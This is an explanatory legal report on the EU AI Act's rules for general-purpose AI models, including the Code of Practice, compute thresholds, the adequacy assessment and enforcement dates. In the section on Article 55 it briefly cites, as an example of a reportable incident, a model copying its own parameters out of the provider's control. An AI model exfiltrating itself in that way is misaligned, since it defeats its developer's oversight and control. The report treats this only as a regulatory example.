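# The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI: Legal Status, Adequacy Assessment and Enforcement Dates

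## Which models the AI Act covers, and from what date

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions start to apply in stages. Most of them concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool for screening job applicants. Chapter V concerns general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into many different systems.

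The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has sole power to enforce Chapter V, which it does through its AI Office. Under Article 3 of the Act, any reference to the AI Office means the Commission (Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, reproduces the article with the latest changes marked). The AI Board is a separate body of member-state representatives that advises on applying the Act.

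The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document drafted by independent experts and dated 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security is for the few that make the most advanced ones. Following the Code is one way to show compliance with the AI Act, and EU officials assessed the Code as adequate for that purpose on 1 August 2025. The duties come from the Act, so they bind companies whether or not they signed the Code.

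### What providers must do

Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, keep it current and give it to the AI Office on request. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what belongs in it, including the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. Providers must also prepare separate information for downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own AI systems. Those companies need to know what the model can and cannot do, and should receive the information without having to ask.

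Article 53 also requires a provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect rightsholders' opt-outs from data mining. The provider must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training. Article 54 requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before putting the model on the market.

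Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk, the most capable class. Their providers must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and intrusion. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), its main interpretation of these rules, count serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable incidents, such as a model copying its own parameters out of the provider's control.

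Open-source providers need not produce either set of documentation, and those outside the EU need not appoint a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about the data used to train it. To qualify for these exemptions, a provider must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model free of charge, and must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use.

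The European Commission reads these conditions strictly. A licence fails if it allows only research use or requires a further licence once a product passes a certain number of monthly users. A model also fails if people can access it only through the provider's own website and that website carries paid advertising, since the Commission treats the advertising as payment. Some models that their makers call "open" will therefore not qualify for the exemption. Models with systemic risk cannot use it.

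### Who counts as a provider

A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under their own name, for money or for free. The provider can be based anywhere. Placing on the market means first supplying the model in the EU in the course of business, which the European Commission interprets broadly to include access through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service or a chatbot on a website. Internal use can also count if the company needs the model to provide a product or service to others, or if the use affects the rights of people in the EU. The Act does not cover models that serve only scientific research and development.

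A developer can also become a provider through another company's product. If a developer supplies a model to a customer outside the EU, and the customer builds it into a system that it then sells in the EU, the developer is the provider of the model. If the developer had clearly and unequivocally ruled out distribution and use in the EU, the customer is the provider instead.

### The compute thresholds

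The Act's definition of a general-purpose model refers to "significant generality" and a wide range of tasks but gives no numerical threshold. Under the European Commission's Guidelines, a model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the elementary calculations a computer performs) and it can generate language, as text or audio, or produce images or video from text. Computer code counts as text.

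The 10^23 figure is derived from a recital of the Act, which says that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so a single compute figure can stand in for both, and 10^23 is typical for a billion-parameter model with plenty of data. The consultation draft had proposed 10^22, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. The Commission raised it tenfold after concluding that the smaller models among its examples were research projects by non-commercial groups, and so poor guides to what the law should cover. The higher figure still covers a fairly large number of models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cited a count by Epoch AI of at least 201 models at that level of compute,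 with another 126 possibly above it.

The criterion is indicative and can misclassify models in either direction. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech. It meets both parts of the criterion but is not a general-purpose model, because it does one narrow job. A smaller model that is competent across a wide range of tasks would be covered despite falling below the threshold. Compute is therefore a convenient first filter, but a provider near the threshold also has to look at what its model can do.

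The Act itself sets the threshold for systemic risk. Article 51 presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission asks providers to count nearly all compute that adds to the model's abilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, even samples that are discarded. Estimates may be off by up to 30%. Providers can leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments and the compute that went into a parent model whose outputs train a smaller one (distillation). A distilled model can therefore be quite capable but have a low official compute count. The Commission can partly address such cases by designating a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

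A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that it will. Because companies allocate computing resources in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before the main training run begins, so notification can fall due months before anyone outside the company sees the model. The notification must include the compute estimate, to two significant figures, and the method behind it.

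A provider may argue in its notification that its model is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the systemic-risk duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. Benchmark results and forecasts can support the argument, but safety measures do not help at this stage because, in the Commission's view, a model with safeguards still presents the risk they are meant to control. The model is compared with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so as those models improve, the argument should become easier to make for a model trained with not much more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

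### Companies that modify someone else's model

The European Commission treats a company that modifies an existing model as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

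Often the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. It should then use a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach this level and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

A modifier that counts as a provider has lighter duties under Article 53 than the original developer, because its documentation, copyright policy and training summary need only cover the modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the duties in Article 55.

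### The legal weight of the Guidelines

Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission acknowledges in the Guidelines, so none of these readings binds a court. The Commission also says that it will base its enforcement on the Guidelines. A provider may act on a different reading of, for example, the one-third rule, but should expect to have to defend it against the Commission and perhaps in court.

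The Commission has promised to review the Guidelines as practice and technology develop, but there is no good evidence that it has revised them yet. The publication page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is dated 18 July 2025 and lists no later revision. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them 28 April 2026 in one passage and 18 July 2026 in another. These dates are probably a mistake, because the rules it summarises also match the 2025 text, including the 10^23 threshold.

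### The timetable

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets out the three dates that matter. Under Article 113, the duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Article 111(3) sets a later deadline, 2 August 2027, for any model that reached the EU market before the duties began to apply.

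From August 2025, the Commission could already designate a model as having systemic risk and accept or reject a provider's arguments against that classification. During the first year, the AI Office also held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission described these dialogues as a first tool of choice and said they would continue after August 2026, with the formal powers available where dialogue is not enough.

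The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards for high-risk AI systems were late. High-risk systems are those with sensitive uses, such as recruitment or law enforcement, or with a safety role in regulated products. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the new dates for these systems as 2 December 2027 in general and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products. Reports of a "delayed" AI Act can therefore mislead readers about the dates for general-purpose models.

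The amendment did not change the dates for general-purpose models. The current version of the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* includes the new high-risk dates but still gives 2 August 2025 for the general-purpose duties and 2 August 2027 for older models.

### Three worked examples

Suppose three providers each release a general-purpose model in the EU. Each model comes from its own training run and has no earlier version on the market.

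| First release in the EU | Duties begin | A fine becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
| October 2025 | On release | 2 August 2026 |
| September 2026 | On release | On release |

The May 2025 model was on the market before the duties applied, so its provider has the full transition period. The provider cannot be in breach of these duties before the summer of 2027, so the Commission cannot fine it for a breach until then. Leaving the work until then would still be unwise, because documentation is harder to reconstruct than to keep.

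The October 2025 model had no such period, so its provider owed the documentation, the copyright policy and the training summary from the first day, although nobody could fine it for lacking them until August 2026. The provider of the September 2026 model has the same duties and can be fined from the first day.

Systemic risk brings the dates forward for the two later models, because notification can be due before release. If the October 2025 model was above 10^25 FLOP and already in training on 2 August 2025, the Commission expected a notification by 16 August 2025. If the provider of the September 2026 model knew in March 2026 that its planned run would cross the threshold, it had to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning this. If it had still not done so on 2 August 2026, it could have been fined from that date, a month before the model's release.

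### When a new release is an old model

The examples treat each release as a separate model, but AI companies often train a model already in use further and sell the result under a new name. Under the Commission's Guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, the main run that builds general capabilities from a large body of data. Everything the same provider later develops from that run, or has someone develop on its behalf, is part of the same model.

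If a provider placed a model on the EU market in May 2025 and releases an improved version from the same pre-training run in September 2026, the new version is legally the May 2025 model and keeps the 2027 deadline. The European Commission accepts this in its answers to providers, noting that the transitional period may still apply to a release "happening now". It defends the rule as a source of legal certainty, because it is hard to say which changes are large enough to make a new model.

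The rule is clear enough for the provider, which knows its own training history, but much less useful to anyone else. The Commission concedes that determining whether a release is a new model may require technical details that are not public, so a customer or journalist cannot work out the deadline from the product's name or launch date. The rule also gives companies some reason to keep building on pre-training runs from before August 2025, though competition probably limits how long that is worthwhile.

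The Guidelines do not address every case, such as a model that is placed on the market in June 2025 below the 10^25 threshold and exceeds it in 2026 after further training. The 2027 deadline seems to apply to the systemic-risk duties as well, because the Commission applies the grace period to older models "throughout their entire lifecycle", but a provider in that position would be wise to ask the AI Office.

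Under the definitions, the grace period depends on when a model was first supplied in the EU. A model that was available only in the United States before August 2025 and reached Europe that autumn gets no grace period, and neither does one that finished pre-training in June 2025 but was first released in October. If another company modifies an older model heavily enough to pass the one-third test, that company becomes the provider of a new model with its own release date.

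### Retraining older models

The European Commission does not require providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 to retrain them, or to make them "unlearn" material, where past actions cannot be undone, where information about the training data is missing, or where retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. The provider has to disclose and justify each such case in its copyright policy and its training summary. A provider that released a model later and expected difficulties was supposed to tell the AI Office how and when it would comply.

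### Whether the first year can still lead to fines

The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. This raises the question of whether it can now fine a provider for what happened in that year.

It is fairly clear that providers can be fined for a breach that was still continuing on 2 August 2026. The European Commission states in section 5.3 of the Guidelines that from that date it will use fines against providers "who are not fully compliant on that date". The provider of the October 2025 model could therefore be fined if it still had no training summary in August 2026. Some companies may well have been in this position. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reported in March 2026 that an AI Office official had complained that larger providers had been hesitant to share information,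 including through the mandatory summary.

The Guidelines do not settle whether the Commission can penalise a provider for a breach that ended before August 2026. Suppose a provider should have notified the Commission of a systemic-risk model in August 2025, did so in January 2026, and has complied ever since. The Commission could argue that the duty was law throughout, and the Guidelines say that the lack of enforcement did not put the duties in question. The provider could point to the words "on that date", which suggest that the Commission was concerned with compliance in August 2026, and to the general principle against retroactive penalties. The provider seems to have the stronger argument, but the Court of Justice would make the final decision.

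Companies that followed the Code can also point to an assurance from the European Commission. It said that if they did not implement every commitment immediately in the first year, the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith and would not consider the Code broken. This did not suspend the duties in the Act, but fining such a company for a lapse it had already corrected would be hard to reconcile with the assurance.

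## How the Code was assessed as adequate, and what that settles

The AI Act required a code of practice to be ready by 2 May 2025, but the drafters finished about ten weeks late. The Commission had published three drafts, the last in March 2025, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. Thirteen independent experts delivered the final text on 10 July 2025, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

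Before it was assessed, the Code had no official standing. Article 56(6), in the wording then in force, required the AI Office and the AI Board to assess whether the Code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and to publish the result. The Commission, which is legally the same body as the AI Office, issued its assessment as Opinion C(2025) 5361 on 1 August 2025. The Board published a separate assessment, which the Commission says was concluded on the same date.

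Both bodies assessed the published text within three weeks, finishing the day before the duties began to apply. The AI Office had also organised the drafting, so only the Board was assessing someone else's work. Board members knew the earlier drafts. According to the minutes in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025), in March they welcomed the changes in the third draft, although several wanted more consultation of member states and longer consultation periods. The Board lists no meetings between 30 June and 24 October 2025, so members probably approved the assessment in writing.

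### What the Commission found

Article 56(6) required the assessors to decide whether the Code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. A code can pass this test without being the strictest or clearest way to meet those duties. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that the Commission concluded the Code "adequately covers" them. The Commission also found that the Code has clear objectives and offers practical tools.

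The transparency chapter's main tool is a Model Documentation Form, where providers record the information the Act requires. Digital Policy Alert notes that the Commission matched the Code's commitments to both sections of Annex XI, the Act's list of required technical documentation. The first section applies to all general-purpose models and the second only to those with systemic risk.

Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* points out that the Code does not cover one of the duties in Article 53, the public summary of training content. A provider that follows the whole Code must still publish that summary. The omission is defensible. Article 56(2) lists the summary's level of detail among the issues a code should cover, but it only requires the AI Office and the Board to "aim" for such coverage, and Article 53 separately requires providers to use a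 template from the AI Office.

According to CADE, the Commission stressed that taking part in the Code does not replace a provider's wider obligations under EU law, particularly copyright law. A provider could follow the copyright chapter and still lose a case brought by a rightsholder.

The safety and security chapter contains ten of the Code's twelve commitments. The Commission linked them to the Act's rules on serious incidents and cybersecurity, and pointed to appendices with guidance on identifying systemic risks, evaluating models and choosing safeguards. According to a second Digital Policy Alert entry with the same title, evaluations can include adversarial testing and simulations. They must be reproducible, and providers must use the results in deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

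The Commission also noted that the Code has no formal key performance indicators, meaning agreed measures of whether the commitments are working. It considered the reporting commitments adequate for now, especially those on systemic risk. The Act requires indicators only "as appropriate", so their absence did not prevent a positive assessment. But it will make the Code harder to monitor, because the AI Office has no standard measures for comparing signatories' reports.

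CADE reports that the AI Office is expected to monitor how providers implement the Code and to coordinate updates at least every two years, which suggests a first update by summer 2027. New technology, new risks or experience with enforcement could prompt an earlier one. The Commission can also reassess whether the Code is adequate.

### The legal form of the assessment

Under the EU treaties, an opinion, unlike a decision, is not binding, and the EU courts cannot annul it. A company that finds the Code too strict, or a campaign group that finds it too weak, would therefore struggle to challenge the Opinion directly.

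Several law firms described the assessment in stronger terms. Covington's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (Inside Global Tech, July 2025) predicted an "adequacy decision" followed by formal adoption through an implementing act, a binding measure that the Commission adopts to carry out EU legislation. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* later referred to "so-called adequacy decisions".

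Calling the assessment an "adequacy decision" is wrong and could mislead readers who know EU data protection law, where that term means a binding finding that another country protects personal data well enough. The AI Act uses the phrase "assessment of the adequacy" of a code.

Latham & Watkins made a more serious mistake when it also wrote that the endorsement gave the Code "general validity". The original Article 56(6), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it general validity within the Union only through an implementing act. There is no sign that the Commission ever adopted one for the Code.

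The Act did not define general validity, so it is hard to know how much this step would have added. It would at least have replaced a non-binding view with a binding legal act, which would have given opponents an act to challenge in court. The Commission would also have had to use the examination procedure, in which a committee of member-state representatives votes on its draft, so governments would have had a formal say over the Code.

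### The fallback if the Code had failed

Under Article 56(9), if the drafters could not finish a code by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could adopt an implementing act with common rules for carrying out the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The implementing act would have bound every provider.

The Commission had a practical reason to accept the Code. Providers' duties were due to apply on 2 August whatever it concluded, and an implementing act setting common rules would have taken time to draft and put to a vote. Rejecting the Code on 1 August would have left providers with neither an accepted code nor common rules when the duties began. There is no evidence that the timing changed the outcome.

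The Act still contains the Commission's fallback power to impose common rules, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows no change to Article 56(9) in 2026. Its deadline of 2 August 2025 applies to an unfinished code, and the article sets no separate date for an inadequate one. The Commission could therefore argue that it may still impose common rules if it later finds the Code inadequate. This reading fits the wording better than a provider's possible reply that the whole provision concerned the situation in August 2025.

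### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

The July 2026 amendment rewrote Article 56(6).

| | Original Article 56(6) | Amended Article 56(6) |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses a code | The AI Office and the Board | The Commission, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion |
| Test | Whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 | The same |
| Who publishes the assessment | The AI Office and the Board | The Commission |
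| Who monitors participants' progress | The AI Office and the Board | The Commission and the Board |
| General validity | The Commission could grant it by implementing act | Removed |

Replacing "AI Office" with "Commission" makes little difference, because the Act already treated the two as the same. The Board's role changes more, from joint assessor to adviser. The original text had no rule for disagreements between the AI Office and the Board. Under the new text the Commission decides, though it must take the Board's opinion very seriously and would presumably have to explain any departure from it.

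The European Parliament and Council of the EU explained why they removed the general-validity power in recital 41 of the amendment. They reasoned that approval by implementing act was not strictly necessary because codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and, in particular, do not create a presumption of conformity, the legal benefit of following a harmonised standard.

The 2025 assessment appears to remain valid after the change. The test is the same, and the new paragraph neither withdraws earlier assessments nor sets an end date for them. Recital 41 also states that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate" under Article 56(6), as the Code was.

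Since the amendment, the Act has contained no procedure for approving a code of practice, but Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to providers who do not adhere to an "approved code of practice". Someone could argue that the Code was never approved in this sense. The recital supports the opposite reading, since it treats a positive assessment as enough. A recital cannot override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear wording, and "approved" is now unclear. The recital also cites Article 54(2), on authorised representatives, which is evidently a mistake for Article 55(2).

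The Commission and the Board assessed the July 2025 text of the Code, so their conclusion may not hold if commitments are later added, removed or rewritten. Article 56(6) does not specify how large a change must be before a new assessment is due. After a substantial change, the Commission would be wise to consult the Board again and publish a new assessment, since providers would otherwise be relying on an assessment of a different text.

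The Commission and the Board have repeated the 2025 procedure once. On 9 July 2026, the day after the date on the amending regulation, they confirmed that a separate code on marking and labelling AI-generated content was adequate. The Commission again lists its own opinion and an assessment from the Board.

### The objection from Members of the European Parliament

In March 2025 a group of Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who had helped to write the Act objected that the draft Code made it voluntary for providers to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They called on Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the Commission, to reject the Code if necessary, as ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported.

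The day before the Code was published, a cross-party group of MEPs sent the Commission written questions about the final text. According to *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025), they criticised weaker provisions on assessing and mitigating risks and "the last-minute removal of key areas", including public transparency. *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Andrews) reported further complaints that the changes narrowed the Act's scope and had been made without consulting Parliament.

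Outside Parliament, civil-society groups and academics also asked for more public transparency, particularly for the documents in which providers describe how they manage risk, according to MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code* (2025). They argued that publishing these documents would be fully in line with the Act. That is probably true, but the Code was assessed against what the Act requires, and neither Article 53 nor Article 55 requires providers to publish them. Removing a commitment to publish them may have been bad policy, but it did not leave any of the Act's duties uncovered.

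The complaint about risk assessment is stronger, because Article 55 does require providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* supports the MEPs on the facts, reporting that the final Code has less detail on what a provider's risk framework should contain and relies more on general principles. The Commission's reasons answer this only in part. The appendices and testing provisions show that the Code deals with the duty, which is all the test requires, but not that two providers following the same principles would be equally thorough.

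The final text seems to have moved towards the critics' position on fundamental rights. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* found that the final text covers a wider range of systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and requires some external evaluation. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and civil-society groups, contributed to the drafting and so had some stake in the result.

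The claim that the changes narrowed the Act is the weakest in legal terms, because providers' duties come from the Act and still apply where the Code omits them. The MEPs still had reason to worry about enforcement in practice. The Commission is the only enforcer, and since it has declared the Code adequate, it is unlikely to pursue signatories for much that the Code omits.

Two of the objectors, Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, who co-chair Parliament's working group on the Act, nevertheless backed the finished Code. They acknowledged that lobbying and geopolitics had shaped the drafting, but considered the outcome balanced and urged all providers to sign and implement the Code in full, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*.

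### What the assessment leaves undecided

The Commission and the Board assessed the text of the Code, not any company's conduct, so their assessment cannot show that a particular provider complies with the Act. The Code's list of objectives, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory may carry out a commitment badly or only on paper, so the AI Office would have to look at what the signatory actually did.

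The assessment also depends on the Commission's reading of Articles 53 and 55, which the Court of Justice can reject. The Court could rule on these articles if a provider appealed against a fine, or if a national court hearing a copyright dispute asked it what Article 53 requires. If the Court held that Article 55 requires more detailed risk assessment than the Code describes, the Act would prevail, and the Commission would have to reconsider whether the Code was still adequate.

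## Signing the Code or complying another way

Article 53(4) of the AI Act lets a provider rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission", according to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. Article 55(2) repeats both rules for models with systemic risk.

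Both provisions cover only the duties in paragraph 1 of their own article. The Code can therefore help a provider show that it has the right documentation, a copyright policy, sound model evaluations or adequate cybersecurity. Following the Code does not satisfy the separate duties to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model under Article 52, appoint a representative under Article 54 or cooperate with the authorities under Article 53(3), so a signatory that fails to notify still breaches the Act.

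### Why a standard would be worth more

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under Article 40(1), a general-purpose model that meets such a standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers, once the EU's Official Journal has published the standard's reference (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). The European Commission says this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who have to disprove compliance.

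Unlike following a harmonised standard, adhering to the Code does not create a presumption of conformity. Suppose the AI Office doubts that a provider adequately tested whether its model could help with cyberattacks. If the provider had followed a harmonised standard on testing, the AI Office would have to show that the provider still fell short. A signatory of the Code can only offer its adherence as evidence, and the AI Office decides how much weight to give it. The difference is smaller if the Commission imposes a fine, because it must first find an infringement whichever route the provider chose.

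Only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) correctly states. Researchers often attribute this presumption to the Code as well. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that compliance with the Code gives it, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) says the same of providers who sign the Code and abide by it. A company that believed this might not record why its measures are sufficient, and would then have little to show the AI Office.

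No harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears to be close. In May 2026 the Commission listed ten areas for which it had requested standards, including risk management and human oversight, and all of them concerned high-risk AI systems. The July 2026 amendment requires the Commission to request more standards, but these also concern high-risk systems and the product laws that apply alongside the Act. Providers will probably depend on the Code for some time, although the European Commission (2025) calls a code of practice a "temporary tool" in its Guidelines.

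Article 53(4) lets providers rely on the Code until a harmonised standard is "published", which could refer to either of two steps. Standards bodies publish a standard first, and the Commission then reviews it before its reference appears in the Official Journal. If "published" meant the first step, providers could lose the right to rely on the Code before the standard gave them a presumption of conformity. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 117 Implementation of harmonised codes of practice by the EU Commission* links the presumption to a standard that the AI Office has assessed as suitable, which supports the later step. It would also make little sense for a standard on cybersecurity alone to end reliance on the Code's copyright chapter.

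### What each choice offers

Any current or future provider can sign the Code by sending the AI Office a form signed by someone with authority to bind the company. There is no deadline, and a signatory can withdraw at any time. If the text changes, the European Commission will invite signatories to sign the new version.

The main benefit of signing every relevant chapter is narrower supervision. The Commission says in the Guidelines that it will focus on monitoring whether signatories adhere to the Code, and that their openness about their measures will earn them "increased trust". The AI Office already knows what a signatory has promised and can start by checking whether the company did it. Signatories also belong to a taskforce on applying the Code consistently, chaired by the AI Office, where they can regularly discuss what the commitments mean.

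A provider can sign only some of the chapters, but it loses these benefits for the chapters it does not sign. For a company without systemic-risk models, the transparency and copyright chapters are enough. It may also sign the safety and security chapter if it specifies which models the measures will cover.

A provider that signs no part of the Code can use its own methods and avoid commitments it thinks go too far. It must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet the Act's requirements. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing these measures with those in the Code. A non-signatory may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models for evaluation throughout each model's lifecycle. The Commission says this is because it will know less about how the company complies, including how it modifies its models after release.

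A non-signatory can copy large parts of the Code. Its gap analysis would then be short, but the Commission has not promised it the lighter supervision that signatories receive.

### The first-year leniency has ended

In its questions and answers on the final Code, the European Commission promised signatories that, for the first year, the AI Office would not "reproach them for violating the AI Act" over commitments they had yet to implement. The Commission was more guarded in its General FAQ, where it wrote that the AI Office would "not necessarily" consider the commitments broken.

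This leniency ended on 2 August 2026, when enforcement began. A company that signs now has a weak case for the same leniency, because the FAQ justified it on the grounds that the Code had only recently been published.

According to the Guidelines, the Commission plans to take into account that the market for external model evaluators is still developing and that their methods may at first be inconsistent. This allowance has no end date and applies to signatories and non-signatories alike. It may help a provider whose external evaluation is imperfect, but it would hardly excuse one that had no evaluation.

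### How the Code affects a fine

When the Commission sets a fine, Article 101(1) requires it to take into account commitments made in codes of practice. The text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page does not specify whether these commitments should lower the fine. In the Guidelines, the Commission says that commitments "implemented in line with" an adequate code may count as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances. Signing alone therefore gives a provider no reason to expect a lower fine.

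A broken commitment could count against a signatory. The Commission can fine only intentional or negligent infringements, and a company that promised a safeguard and then omitted it would struggle to argue that it did not know what was expected. But a company that carefully followed a text the Commission had declared adequate would have a good defence against an accusation of negligence.

Breaking the Code is not in itself punishable, because Article 101 refers to infringements of the Act. If a signatory drops one of the Code's measures but meets the same duty in another way, the Commission cannot fine it for that, though it would still have reason to ask for an explanation.

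### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that some 26 companies were among the first to sign, on 1 August 2025. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 full signatories:

- Large technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and ServiceNow
- Companies known mainly for their language models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere and Aleph Alpha
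- Others: WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta

The page lists xAI separately as a signatory of the safety and security chapter only. The list is shorter than it was on the first day, so some of the original companies must have left it. The Commission doesn't explain why, and warns that new signatures can take time to appear.

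Only a few firms make models with systemic risk, so which companies have signed the Code matters more than how many. The European Commission says that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed. Meta and leading Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have not.

### Meta's refusal

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path" on AI. According to PPC Land, the company objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained measures beyond the scope of the Act.

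The Commission's reply to complaints like Meta's is that the Code imposes no obligations and does not exceed the Act. It is right that the Code imposes no obligations, since nobody has to sign. Its claim that the Code does not exceed the Act is harder to establish, and the adequacy assessment does not settle it, because a code could cover all the Act's duties and still ask for more. But a company that objects to particular measures can refuse the chapter that contains them, as xAI did, so Meta's complaint does not fully explain why it rejected all three chapters.

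Meta has since accepted a different EU code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, as De Biase reported in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (2026). Signing that code does not help show compliance with Articles 53 and 55.

Meta has not signed the Code but still plans new releases in Europe. On 30 November 2026 the Commission confirmed that Meta had informed it of the coming EU launch of its Muse AI agent, according to *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν* (Κωστάκη, 2026). If the agent runs on a model that is new under the Guidelines, Meta will have to show by its own means that the model complies from the day of release.

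### xAI as a worked example

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, announced its partial signature in a post on X in July 2025. It said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code were harmful to innovation and that the copyright provisions were an overreach. The Commission's list showed no change in its position by September 2026.

The table shows what this choice means for a model with systemic risk.

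| Duty | How xAI can show compliance |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation, Article 53(1)(a) | Its own means |
| Information for downstream providers, Article 53(1)(b) | Its own means |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Its own means |
| Public summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | The AI Office's template, as for every provider |
| Model evaluation, Article 55(1)(a) | Safety and security chapter |
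| Assessing and mitigating systemic risks, Article 55(1)(b) | Safety and security chapter |
| Reporting serious incidents, Article 55(1)(c) | Safety and security chapter |
| Cybersecurity, Article 55(1)(d) | Safety and security chapter |
| Notification and authorised representative, Articles 52 and 54 | Directly under the Act |

For the first two duties, xAI could give the AI Office a document covering each item of information the Act lists in Annexes XI and XII. It can reuse the safety records it keeps under the chapter it signed for part of this, because Annex XI requires the technical documentation of a systemic-risk model to describe how the provider evaluated the model. It still has to prove separately that the documentation is complete.

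Compliance is harder to show for copyright, because the Act requires a policy but gives few details. xAI rejected the Code's copyright chapter but must still comply with Article 53(1)(c). It would have to explain how it identifies and respects rightsholders' opt-outs from data mining, and why its method works as well as the chapter's measures.

### How reliance on the Code goes wrong

The simplest mistake is to sign the Code and then fail to implement it. The Act allows a provider to use the Code to demonstrate compliance, so the provider needs records of what it actually did, such as test results and the decisions that followed from them. Shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI outlined how its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code, as Daws reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (2026). A public statement of this kind can help the AI Office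 decide what to examine, but it proves little by itself and is a poor substitute for records.

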